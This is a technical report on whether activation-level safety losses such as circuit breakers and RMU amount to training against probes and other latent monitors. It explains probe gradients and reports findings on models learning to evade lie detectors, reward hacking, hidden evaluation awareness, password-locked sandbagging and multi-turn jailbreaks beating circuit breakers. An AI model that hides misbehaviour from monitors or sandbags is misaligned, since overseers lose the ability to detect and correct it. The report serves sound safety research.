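# Do representation-level safety losses amount to training against a latent monitor?

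## Activations, probes and the question being asked

Developers make a language model safer mostly by training on its text, rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. Since about 2024, a second family of methods has targeted the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. Circuit breakers, the best known of these methods, train a model so that its activations on harmful text move away from their original values. Over roughly the same period, critics have warned about a related practice, training a model against a tool that reads its activations. They argue that such training can leave the bad behaviour in place and change only how the network represents it, so that the tool no longer detects it. The question is whether methods like circuit breakers are a case of this practice, which depends on what the two kinds of loss do to a network.

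### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers for each token, and it uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language introduction to a tool for reading these lists, calls them activations and compares them to neural activity in the brain. They encode the information the model is using, but people can't interpret them just by looking. In this report, an activation, written h, is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token position. It has about a thousand entries in a small model and many thousands in a large one.

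Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a single running vector passes through all the layers at each token position. Researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + f(h)

The function f also takes in the streams at earlier token positions, which is how information moves from one token to another. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless some layer subtracts it. A tool that reads one layer therefore captures the stream only at that layer, and later layers continue to change it.

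Single entries of h seldom mean anything alone. The essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy version of what researchers found when they looked: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, 2 and 3 bread. A concept corresponds to a pattern across entries, and the simplest kind of pattern is a direction, a unit vector in the space of activations. In the essay's example the model has three neurons. A researcher collects activations while the model processes various texts about cats, averages them and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is the cat direction. Divided by its length it becomes (0.92, 0, 0.40), and the amount of "cat" in any other activation is the component along this vector, which a dot product computes. The activation (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) has a cat component of 0.54, and the 0.9 in the middle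 contributes nothing to it. (In practice researchers usually subtract the average over texts that are not about cats, since otherwise the direction also picks up whatever all texts have in common.)

### Probes and other latent monitors

A linear probe turns a direction into a detector. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, b is a single number, and the sigmoid converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. With w = (8, 0, 3.5) and b = −4, the average cat activation above scores 0.97, and the activation (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.04. Researchers use logistic regression, a standard statistical procedure, on activations with known labels to find the values of w and b that best separate the two classes.

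Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained probes to detect toxicity in Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. They had the model respond to toxic online comments, averaged its activations over each response of up to 64 tokens, and used a separate text classifier to label the response as toxic or not. They then fitted probes on 500 examples each and chose layer 20, where toxicity was easiest to separate. Because the labels came from a text classifier, these probes can at best reproduce a judgement that could already be made from the text, and Wehner and Fritz present the set-up only as a proof of concept. Probes might be more useful for detecting things like lying, which the text may not reveal, but labels for these are harder to get.

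The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers shorten it to AUC). It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. After ordinary fine-tuning with no probe involved, probes on Wehner and Fritz's model had an AUROC of about 0.96. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, but an alarm also depends on a threshold. If training lowers every score, so that harmful texts now score 0.3 and harmless ones 0.1, AUROC is still 1, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 misses every harmful text.

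*God Help Us* calls probes the dumbest possible technique, but reports that far more elaborate maps of a model's concepts have generally failed to beat simpler methods at jobs such as lie detection. The worry about training against detectors also applies to detectors other than probes. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, allows any system that takes in activations and outputs one or more numbers. His extreme case is a team of researchers who stop the model at every step, study the activations for a week and write down a score for scheming from 0 to 10. Here, *latent monitor* means any detector that reads activations and outputs a score for unwanted behaviour.

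### Reading activations and training on them

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets. Its activations are what comes out when those weights meet a particular text. Training defines a loss L, a number that is low when the model does what its developers want, and repeatedly nudges the weights θ in the direction that lowers it:

θ (new) = θ − η × (gradient of L with respect to θ)

where η is a small step size. No step of this procedure sets an activation directly. When the loss contains a term that depends on h, the chain rule of calculus carries the effect back to the weights. Write g for the gradient of that term with respect to h, and J(x) for the matrix that records how much each entry of h on text x responds to each weight. The gradient with respect to the weights is then J(x)ᵀg, and to a first approximation the activation on text x moves by −η J(x)J(x)ᵀg.

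The same step also shifts the activation on any other text x′, by −η J(x′)J(x)ᵀg, which will rarely be exactly zero because both texts run through the same weights. So a loss that changes activations on harmful text also disturbs those on harmless text, and methods of this kind need some way to keep the latter stable. Weights in layers above the one where h is measured don't affect h, so this term of the loss gives them no gradient, and only the rest of the training objective can change them.

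Monitoring a model stops before any of this. The weights stay fixed, and the score goes to a person or a filter. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking (collecting reward by cheating on the task), and it has built probes to catch this in real time. The tool behind Anthropic's introduction, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), is more ambitious. It uses one copy of a language model trained to describe an activation in words and a second copy trained to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. The training changed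 the two copies but left the audited model unchanged.

Training on activations closes the circuit. In one of their experiments Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned their model on toxic comments with the loss

L = L(language modelling) + λ·p(h)

where p is the toxicity probe, held frozen, and λ sets how much it counts. Every step now lowers the probe's score as well as the ordinary error. A term like this, which raises the loss or lowers the reward when a latent monitor's score is high, is a detector penalty.

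Circuit breakers at least look different, because their loss uses a geometric target instead of a detector. The target is for the new activation to be at right angles to the original model's activation on the same harmful text. A loss that compares activations with a geometric target is a target loss. Target losses and latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well under perturbations to its activations, make up the wider family of representation-level safety losses.

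### Where the warning comes from

The classic statement of this concern is item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2022. Yudkowsky grants that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts, but argues that it also partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summarizes this as "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In item 26, he argues that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not tell anybody how to build a strong one that isn't. Using that knowledge as a training signal is the obvious next idea, and item 27 is his reply to it. He does not estimate the proportion between the two effects, although a great deal depends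 on it.

In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique", and the name stuck. His rule, which Byrnes quotes at length, is to train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the technique used to analyse that method. He argues that developers rely on this analysis to detect misbehaviour, and that training on it would make it useless for that purpose. Byrnes agrees for ordinary language model training, but wants to study an exception in which the design is closer to the brain and the reward cannot directly rewrite the part of the system that the interpretability tool reads.

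Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 as a defence against harmful outputs, before the taboo had a name. They made losses on activations an ordinary safety technique. Read literally, Mowshowitz's rule covers circuit breakers, because activations are part of the method and not the output. But he justifies the rule as a way to avoid losing a tool for analysis, and it is far from obvious that a loss with no detector in it takes away any such tool.

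The question has become more pressing because developers now rely more on activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as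 intended, and similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If representation-level safety losses make activations unreliable for monitoring, developers are damaging their fallback with a method they adopted for safety. But if the losses do no such harm, a taboo that includes them would deprive developers of a useful safeguard for no benefit.

### Three readings of the question

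"Amount to" can mean several things, and people who disagree about circuit breakers may be answering different questions.

The question may be about form, that is, whether a target loss can be rewritten as a penalty on some detector's score. On Byrnes's wide definition the answer is almost automatically yes, because a loss on activations is already a function from activations to a number. He concedes this for the simplest case when he says there is no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with one more output. An informative answer has to say which detector the loss would correspond to, and whether that detector picks up anything that someone monitoring for misbehaviour would care about.

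The question may instead be which changes to the network lower the loss, and whether hiding a behaviour is one of the easy ones. For a linear probe, the gradient with respect to the activation h lies along the probe's weight vector w for every text. For a circuit breaker, the gradient depends on the original model's activation, so it differs from token to token. The rest of the objective also matters. Wehner and Fritz's language-modelling term trained their model to imitate toxic comments while the probe term pushed the toxicity score down, so a model could have satisfied both by staying toxic and evading the probe. A training run that doesn't reward the harmful behaviour lacks that particular incentive.

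The most practically important reading of the question is whether detectors still work after training. Wehner and Fritz checked this in two ways that are common in the literature. A held-out probe, which plays no part in training the model, shows whether a monitor built beforehand still works. A retrained probe, which is fitted to the model's activations after training, shows whether the information is still there for a new monitor to find. A model can fail the first check and pass the second, in which case an operator cannot rely on an old probe but can fit a new one if they have the labelled data.

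How much training degrades a detector should also depend on how closely the detector resembles the measure used in training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 reply to Mowshowitz's rule from the research group Aether, distinguishes two kinds of resemblance: two measures may degrade together when training optimizes against one of them, or they may miss the same misbehaviour from the start.

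There is some evidence that the form of a loss doesn't settle its effect on monitoring, since a loss that isn't computed from activations can still make them harder for probes to read. Wehner and Fritz also trained their model to prefer the less toxic of two responses, once with a probe as the judge and once with a text classifier. Held-out and retrained probes both did worse after the text-classifier run than after the probe run, even though the text classifier's training signal didn't use activations. This was a single run of each kind on a very small model, and the results were noisy.

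## Training against a latent monitor

The definition of a detector penalty leaves open how the monitor's score reaches the weights, and Wehner and Fritz alone used two routes. In their fine-tuning experiment the gradient ran through the probe and into the network. In their preference experiment the probe only picked which responses to train on. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, draws a similar line. Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, separates adding a probe score to the loss and differentiating through it from adding the score to the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), where no gradient passes through the probe. (His list also includes adding or deleting directions in the activations during training. That involves no score, so it isn't a detector penalty.)

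### A frozen probe in the loss

The simplest version is the loss from that fine-tuning experiment, L = L_task + λ·p(h), where L_task is the ordinary loss and p(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b) is the frozen probe's score. The chain rule gives the push on the activation. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1−p), and the derivative of w·h + b with respect to h is w, so

gradient of the penalty with respect to h = λ·p(1−p)·w

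For example, if the activation is h = (2, 1), the probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and λ = 1, then the probe's score p is sigmoid(2), about 0.88. Then p(1−p) is about 0.105, and the gradient is about (0.105, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty pushes the first entry down but puts no pressure on the second, even if the second also carries information about harm.

The second entry may still move, because both entries depend on the same weights. In the notation of the previous section, a training step changes the activation by −η J Jᵀg, where g is the gradient above. If J Jᵀ has rows (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1), the step is −η × (0.105, 0.03). But the movement in the second entry doesn't affect the score, and the penalty wouldn't counteract a later change back.

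The factor p(1−p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Among the texts the probe flags, those with the highest scores therefore get the weakest gradient. With a first entry of 6 instead of 2, for example, the score is 0.998 and the gradient is about forty times weaker. A developer can avoid this by penalizing −log(1−p), whose gradient, λ·p·w, differs in size but has the same direction.

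Wehner and Fritz average the activations over all the tokens in a training batch before the probe scores them. With N tokens, each token's activation gets the same push, λ·p(1−p)·w/N, whether the token is an insult or a comma. They also tried switching between ten probes from batch to batch, which replaces one direction with ten in a space of about a thousand dimensions.

### A probe that learns during training

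The probe can also keep learning while the model trains. The method is older than the safety debate and comes partly from work on fairness. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets, for instance to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and wanted the activations not to reveal the author's race, gender or age. An encoder turns the tweet into h, and a classifier predicts the sentiment from h. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute from the same h. The objective is

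min over encoder and classifier, max over adversary, of L_task − λ·L_adv

where L_adv is the adversary's prediction error. The adversary's updates reduce that error and the encoder's updates increase it. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary does both in one backward pass. It hands h to the adversary unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so the encoder receives the opposite of what would help the adversary.

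Suppose both entries of the two-entry activation reveal harm. Once the first entry looks the same on harmful and harmless texts, the frozen probe with w = (1, 0) gives no further useful training signal. An adversary would be refitted at that point, and its weight vector would move close to (0, 1). The loss would then have a gradient on the second entry, which it never had with the frozen probe. Training against the adversary keeps removing information about harm wherever the adversary finds it, and the pressure stops only when no probe of the adversary's type can do better than guessing.

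If the adversary has unlimited flexibility, is perfectly fitted, and has its error measured by cross-entropy, then L_adv equals H(a|h), the uncertainty about the attribute a that remains once h is known. Raising L_adv then lowers the mutual information between the activation and the attribute, H(a) − H(a|h), by the same amount. Real adversaries have limited flexibility and lag behind the encoder as it changes. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, a classifier trained afterwards could still recover some of the information about the attribute that the adversary had missed.

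Fairness work aims for activations that no classifier can read, which is close to the worst outcome for someone who wants to monitor a model. Nanda is therefore more worried about probes that developers refit during training, say every 100 steps, than about frozen ones. He expects refitting to produce models that are hard to probe at all, whereas after training against a frozen probe, somebody can probably fit a new one. A commenter on his post objected that if the activations have so far shifted only in ways a new probe can follow, the next shift will probably be of the same kind. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more optimization pressure on "the property of being probeable". The min-max objective supports Nanda's view because it rewards being unreadable to a whole class of probes, though it doesn't show how quickly training reaches that point.

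### A probe score as a reward

In RL the model writes a response y, some procedure assigns it a reward r, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. If the reward comes from a probe on the model's own activations, it depends on the weights θ in two ways. They determine the probability π_θ(y) of each response, and they also determine the activation h_θ(y) that the model computes on it. The expected reward is

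V(θ) = E[r(y, h_θ(y))] = Σ π_θ(y)·r(y, h_θ(y)), summed over all responses y

The product rule splits the gradient into two sums, and the identity ∇π = π·∇log π turns both back into averages over the model's own responses:

∇V = E[r·∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇_θ r(y, h_θ(y))]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this two-term gradient for a very general class of models. The term with ∇log π changes which texts are likely, and the term with ∇_θ r changes the score a given text receives. For a reward of r = −λ·p(h), the second term is the average of −λ·p(1−p)·J(y)ᵀw, which is the frozen-probe penalty from before, applied to text the model wrote itself.

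Standard policy-gradient training computes only the ∇log π term. Its derivation assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the weights, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *REAL*. They train models to grade texts with numbers, and their reward depends on the model's own predicted grade, so they need to add back the missing term, the gradient of the reward. A developer who plugs a probe into an ordinary RL pipeline leaves this term out, because the pipeline only uses the probe's score to weight the update.

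For example, suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt with probability 0.6 and a harmless one with probability 0.4, and the probe scores these replies 0.9 and 0.1. If the reward is minus the score, the average reward is −0.58. The harmful reply's reward is 0.32 below the average and the harmless reply's is 0.48 above it, so training makes the harmful reply less likely. This calculation uses the probe's scores but not its weight vector w, so a person who read the two replies and gave them the same scores would have caused the same update.

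Leaving out part of a gradient is sometimes harmless. RL pipelines often include in the reward a penalty for straying from the original model, commonly the log-ratio log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), which also depends on the weights. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this case the omitted term averages to zero, because E[∇log π] = Σ∇π = ∇(Σπ) = ∇1 = 0. No such identity holds for a probe score, so ordinary RL on a probe score isn't true gradient ascent on the expected reward. It omits the part of the gradient that would push activations directly along w.

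Some set-ups have no such term to leave out. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) puts a probe on the activations of the model being trained, usually turns the probe's score into a yes-or-no flag, and subtracts reward from flagged responses. The flag is a step function of h, so its derivative is zero wherever it is defined. The paper also tries screening, which is only loosely a detector penalty because flagged responses are dropped from training and have no effect on the weights.

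The activations can still drift, since every update changes the weights that compute them, and this happens even with no monitor in the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tracks a probe that was accurate on the original model through RL with verifiable rewards. A positive score means the probe classifies the answer to a problem as derivable. In ten of the trained models, the mean score on underivable problems was between +2 and +13, so the original threshold misclassified a typical one as derivable. However, derivable problems averaged +22 to +27 and the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so the probe mostly ranked derivable problems above underivable ones.

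When the probe's score is part of the reward, the drift may bias that score. Wong and colleagues score the same text using the original model's activations and the trained model's, and find that the trained model's score can fall during training even though no gradient passes through the probe.

### A probe on a frozen copy

A developer can eliminate the ∇_θ r term by having the probe read a different network. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses this set-up to discourage performative reasoning, meaning steps that a model writes for show. The model being trained writes its reasoning, a separate frozen copy of the original model processes the same text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. If the original weights are θ₀, the reward is r(y, h_θ₀(y)). Changing θ doesn't affect h_θ₀(y), so ∇_θ r is zero and the ordinary policy gradient is exact. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which rewards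 a model for writing useful training tasks, points out that the model therefore can't improve its reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) apply the idea to false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. When a probe flags a claim as doubtful, the model maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes use the frozen model's activations to grade the retractions and corrections. The researchers trained these two probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, and grading a response with them costs about a ninetieth as much as with the Gemini pipeline.

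For the model being trained, a probe on a frozen copy is a text classifier. The reward depends only on the words, so a text that the copy misinterprets still earns a high reward. This setup also loses one of the main advantages of probes, that they might reveal a model's knowledge or intentions while it writes. The copy only processes the text afterwards, so if training has given the model a new reason for writing the same words, the copy's activations won't show it. Wong and colleagues note that many earlier experiments used a frozen copy, and they consider the model's own activations the more realistic choice for production training. An experiment with a frozen copy can show that a probe judges text well, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a model trains against a probe on its own activations.

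### A probe that labels preference pairs

The probe can also finish its work before training starts. Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses from the original model to each of 10,000 prompts and had the probe score them. The response with the lowest toxicity score became the preferred one and the response with the highest became the rejected one. They then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for each pair is

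−log sigmoid(β·[log(π_θ(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and β a constant. No probe score appears in it. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 produces the same label as a pair with 0.9 and 0.1, and the probe never sees anything the model writes later on.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, study a less direct setup. They simulate cheap labellers who prefer deceptive answers unless a lie detector, a linear probe on a middle layer, flags them. An undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so the labels favour an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. They use the detector only for labelling. In their RL runs, they train a separate reward model on the labels, then use it to train the target model.

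Here the probe affects the weights only indirectly, through the labels, but Cundy and Gleave note that the best policy under such labels is still to lie in ways the detector misses. Their models became honest under some settings and evasive under others. So blocking the gradient through the probe doesn't remove any incentive to evade it that the labels create.

### Reward models and the dispute over RL

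Whether the reward model in that pipeline counts as a latent monitor depends on the definition. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear head on its last layer. The head computes r = w·h + b, where h is the last-layer activation at the final token. This is the same computation as a linear probe without the sigmoid. The head takes activations as input and outputs a low number for unwanted behaviour, so on a wide definition developers have been training against latent monitors since they began using reward models.

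Developers usually train the whole reward model, but a reward model can also be a small probe added to a frozen network. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its RL reward from such a probe on a judge model. The probe predicts whether GPT-4o would say that a response meets a given criterion, and the 500 labelled responses used to build it cost about $2.43. It seems equally fair to call this probe a reward model or a latent monitor.

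A better way to divide these methods is by whose activations the detector reads. A reward model is a separate network that normally stays fixed during RL, so it belongs with the frozen copies. Training hard against it may make its scores worthless, but those scores only ever rated text. The "most forbidden technique" warning is about losing the ability to read the model being trained, and the threat is most direct when the monitor reads that model's own activations. The monitor does so when it is a frozen probe in the loss, an adversary that learns alongside the model, or a probe on the model's own activations that supplies the reward. Frozen copies and preference labels are detector penalties in a weaker sense, although training with them can still cause drift.

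In the comments under his post, Nanda said he thought using a probe score in an RL reward was less concerning than using it in the loss, because no gradient flows through the probe, though he allowed that it could still break the probe. A commenter guessed the reverse, that a model trained by RL would quickly learn not to trigger the probe and this evasion would generalize to more probes, while a gradient through one probe would most likely make only that probe ineffective. Nanda answered that reward models with a linear head are basically probes on the final residual stream, and that nothing really bad seemed to have happened to interpretability as a result of using them. He called it an open question how easily a probe breaks, and said he would rather settle it by research.

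The two gradients give some support to each side. RL updates lack the ∇_θ r term and don't contain w, so training gets no direct information about which way to move the activations. RL also explores by sampling different texts, and within a given update the activation on each text is fixed. Schulman and colleagues note that estimates of this kind need only the value of the reward and tend to be noisier than ones that use its derivative. These differences suggest that RL should be slower to find a way around a probe. In the commenter's favour, training with a gradient along w can lower the score through a small shift along w, which barely affects a probe whose weight vector points in a different direction. RL has no such shortcut, so a change that lowers the score may be broader, though we can't tell from the algebra whether it will be.

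Reward models are a weak precedent for Nanda's argument, because they read the activations of a separate network, whereas the dispute is about probes on the activations of the model being trained.

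## Circuit breakers and other losses that set a target for activations

Circuit breakers also train on the model's own activations, but without a detector or a score. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduces them as a family of methods and mainly tests one, Representation Rerouting. This method runs harmful text through the original model and a copy, and trains the copy so that its activations move away from the original's.

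### Representation Rerouting step by step

The method needs two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers to them, and dropped any that closely resembled the test cases in HarmBench, the benchmark they later used for evaluation. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change, including ordinary instructional conversations and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B, which already refuses most harmful requests, the retain set also includes examples of refusals.

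The original model stays frozen, and training changes the copy through low-rank adapters, which are small additions to its weight matrices. Training keeps a matrix W fixed and learns two narrow matrices, A and B, and the copy uses W + BA in place of W. With rank-16 adapters, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns requires learning about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. BA normally starts at zero, so the two models are identical at first. Zou and colleagues put adapters in layers 0 to 20 and compare activations at layers 10 and 20.

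On harmful text, the loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h_orig)), where cos(h, h_orig) = h·h_orig / (‖h‖ ‖h_orig‖)

Here h is the copy's activation, h_orig is the original model's activation at the same layer and token, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose h_orig is (2, 1). At the start h is also (2, 1) and the loss is 1. If training moves h to (0, 1), the loss falls to 0.45. At (−1, 2) the two vectors are at right angles and the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 at (−2, −1), which points the opposite way from h_orig. Without the ReLU the loss there would be −1, and training would keep turning h until it had reversed.

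On the retain set, the loss is the distance L_r = ‖h − h_orig‖, which is zero only if the activation has not changed at all. At step t of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T)·L_s + α(t/2T)·L_r

For Llama-3-8B, α is 10. The two weights start at about 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each. Training therefore starts by disrupting the activations on harmful text, with little weight on limiting damage elsewhere, and gradually gives more weight to repairing that damage. It takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

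The gradient of the cosine with respect to h is

(1/‖h‖)·(h_orig/‖h_orig‖ − cos(h, h_orig)·h/‖h‖)

This vector is perpendicular to h, so to a first approximation a step along it turns the activation without changing its length. The gradient's length is sin(φ)/‖h‖, where φ is the angle between the two activations. The gradient is therefore small when the activations point in nearly the same direction and largest just before they reach 90 degrees, where the ReLU sets it to zero. The angle starts at zero, so in exact arithmetic the first step would do nothing. Rounding errors are presumably enough to get training started.

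The circuit breaker set includes some harmful answers without the requests that would have led to them, because Llama-3-8B has learned to refuse. If the request is present, the activations on the answer may still carry the model's tendency to refuse, and pushing them away from their original values could damage that tendency. An answer alone puts the model in roughly the state it would be in if refusal had already failed, which is when the circuit breaker is needed. Adding such examples lowered the average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3-8B from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

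The loss on harmful text is zero once every activation it covers is at least 90 degrees from the original, whatever its length. Half of all directions qualify. The word "rerouting" is therefore a little misleading, because the loss specifies no destination. Zou and colleagues mention a refusal direction as a possible target but leave it to future work. In practice a harmful answer usually turns into gibberish partway through. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025), Yang, Chen and colleagues count these random and repeated tokens as a drawback of the method, since a coherent refusal would serve the user better. As a remedy, Zou and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a probe to detect the disrupted state, which is visible in the activations, then stop the answer and show a message instead.

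### Results in 2024 and since

Zou and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests alone and under nine kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get round a model's refusal training). Averaged over these ten settings, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complies with) fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. An earlier version of Mistral-7B, trained against one kind of attack, averaged 31.7%.

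The cost in capability was small. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following marked out of 10, went from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. Refusals of harmless requests from real users rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and from 2.2% to 6.2%. The method also worked on a model that could call software tools, where compliance with harmful requests fell from 58% to 8%. (A probe that halted generation also reduced attack success, though by less.)

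Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon found that this evaluation had overstated the robustness of the method.

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. The original claims covered only single-turn conversations, and the defense proved much weaker in a multi-turn test. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful goals. Of these attempts, 54.2% succeeded against the circuit-broken Llama-3-8B, only slightly fewer than against the original model. The exact figure is uncertain because the language model that judged the attempts did not always agree with the researchers' own standard, but it is far above 3.8%.

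*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tests circuit breakers on 100 adversarial prompts. The share of safe responses rose from 44% to 74% on Mistral but fell from 84% to 65% on Llama-3. The Llama-3 drop is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, in which the success rate of the same type of attack on that model fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. The 2026 paper also promotes a rival defence and describes circuit breakers as mapping inputs to a predefined refusal direction, which Representation Rerouting does not do. Its Llama-3 figure deserves little weight until somebody reproduces it.

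Circuit breaking has worked better as a way to lock an ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses test models that hide what they can do unless the prompt contains a password. An intervention on the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance from a plain locked model, but it worsened the performance of one locked with Representation Rerouting (−11%). Fine-tuning and the other techniques recovered at most 19% from the rerouted model. The paper limits its claim to the fixed interventions it tested and describes the ability as "gated, not destroyed".

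Researchers have also proposed successors. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replace the cosine with plain distances. If v is the difference between the new and the original activation, their loss is

L = ½‖v_safe‖ − a·‖v_unsafe‖ − b·S + c·KL

where a, b and c are weights. S is the average cosine similarity between the new activations on different unsafe prompts, and rewarding it is meant to gather them around one refusal-like direction instead of scattering them. KL measures how far the model's output probabilities on safe text have moved from the original model's. This loss has no zero to aim for, because the second term keeps falling as the unsafe activations move further away. Yousefpour and colleagues report better results than circuit breakers, with attack success down by as much as 95%.

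All of these losses have trouble with borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones and found that the probes classified most of the borderline prompts as harmful. A loss that moves activations on harmful text will therefore tend to move activations on borderline prompts too. In their tests, one existing defence cut attack success on Llama-3-8B to 5.46%, but the model refused 75.96% of the borderline prompts. They propose giving a harmful example less weight if its activations resemble those of the borderline prompts.

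### Random vectors and noise

Circuit breakers grew out of an unlearning method. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to make models lose knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its loss has two parts:

L_forget = average over tokens of ‖h − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens of ‖h − h_orig‖²

The total loss is L_forget + α·L_retain. The vector u is a random direction with no negative entries, drawn once and held fixed, and the number c scales it to make the target long. The researchers' experiments suggested that later layers process unusually long activations poorly. RMU needs to compute the loss at only one layer, and it updates the weights of that layer and the two before it. The forget set is biology papers and cybersecurity documents, and the retain set is Wikipedia text.

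RMU lowered the accuracy of the open model Zephyr-7B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Random guessing gets 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU is still a standard baseline, though newer methods have begun to outperform it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that a method called UUE gets lower accuracy than RMU on both hazardous subjects and slightly higher MMLU scores.

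Zero loss is a much stricter condition for RMU than for Representation Rerouting. RMU's forget loss is zero only if the activation at every token of the hazardous text equals the single vector c·u. Later layers would then receive the same vector for every token and could not tell one hazardous text from another. In practice, training stops well short of this, and the target can be hard even to approach. When Zou and colleagues replaced their own loss with RMU's, training failed to converge on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss gave a lower average attack success rate than their cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5).

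Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, had a different threat in mind: somebody who obtains a model's weights and fine-tunes it to be harmful. They wanted to leave such a person little to recover. Their loss is

L = L_stability + α·L_noise − β·L_ascent

L_stability is the ordinary language-modelling loss on harmless text. L_ascent is the same loss on harmful answers, and because it enters with a minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting them. The noise term is

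L_noise = KL(p(h | x) ‖ N(0, I))

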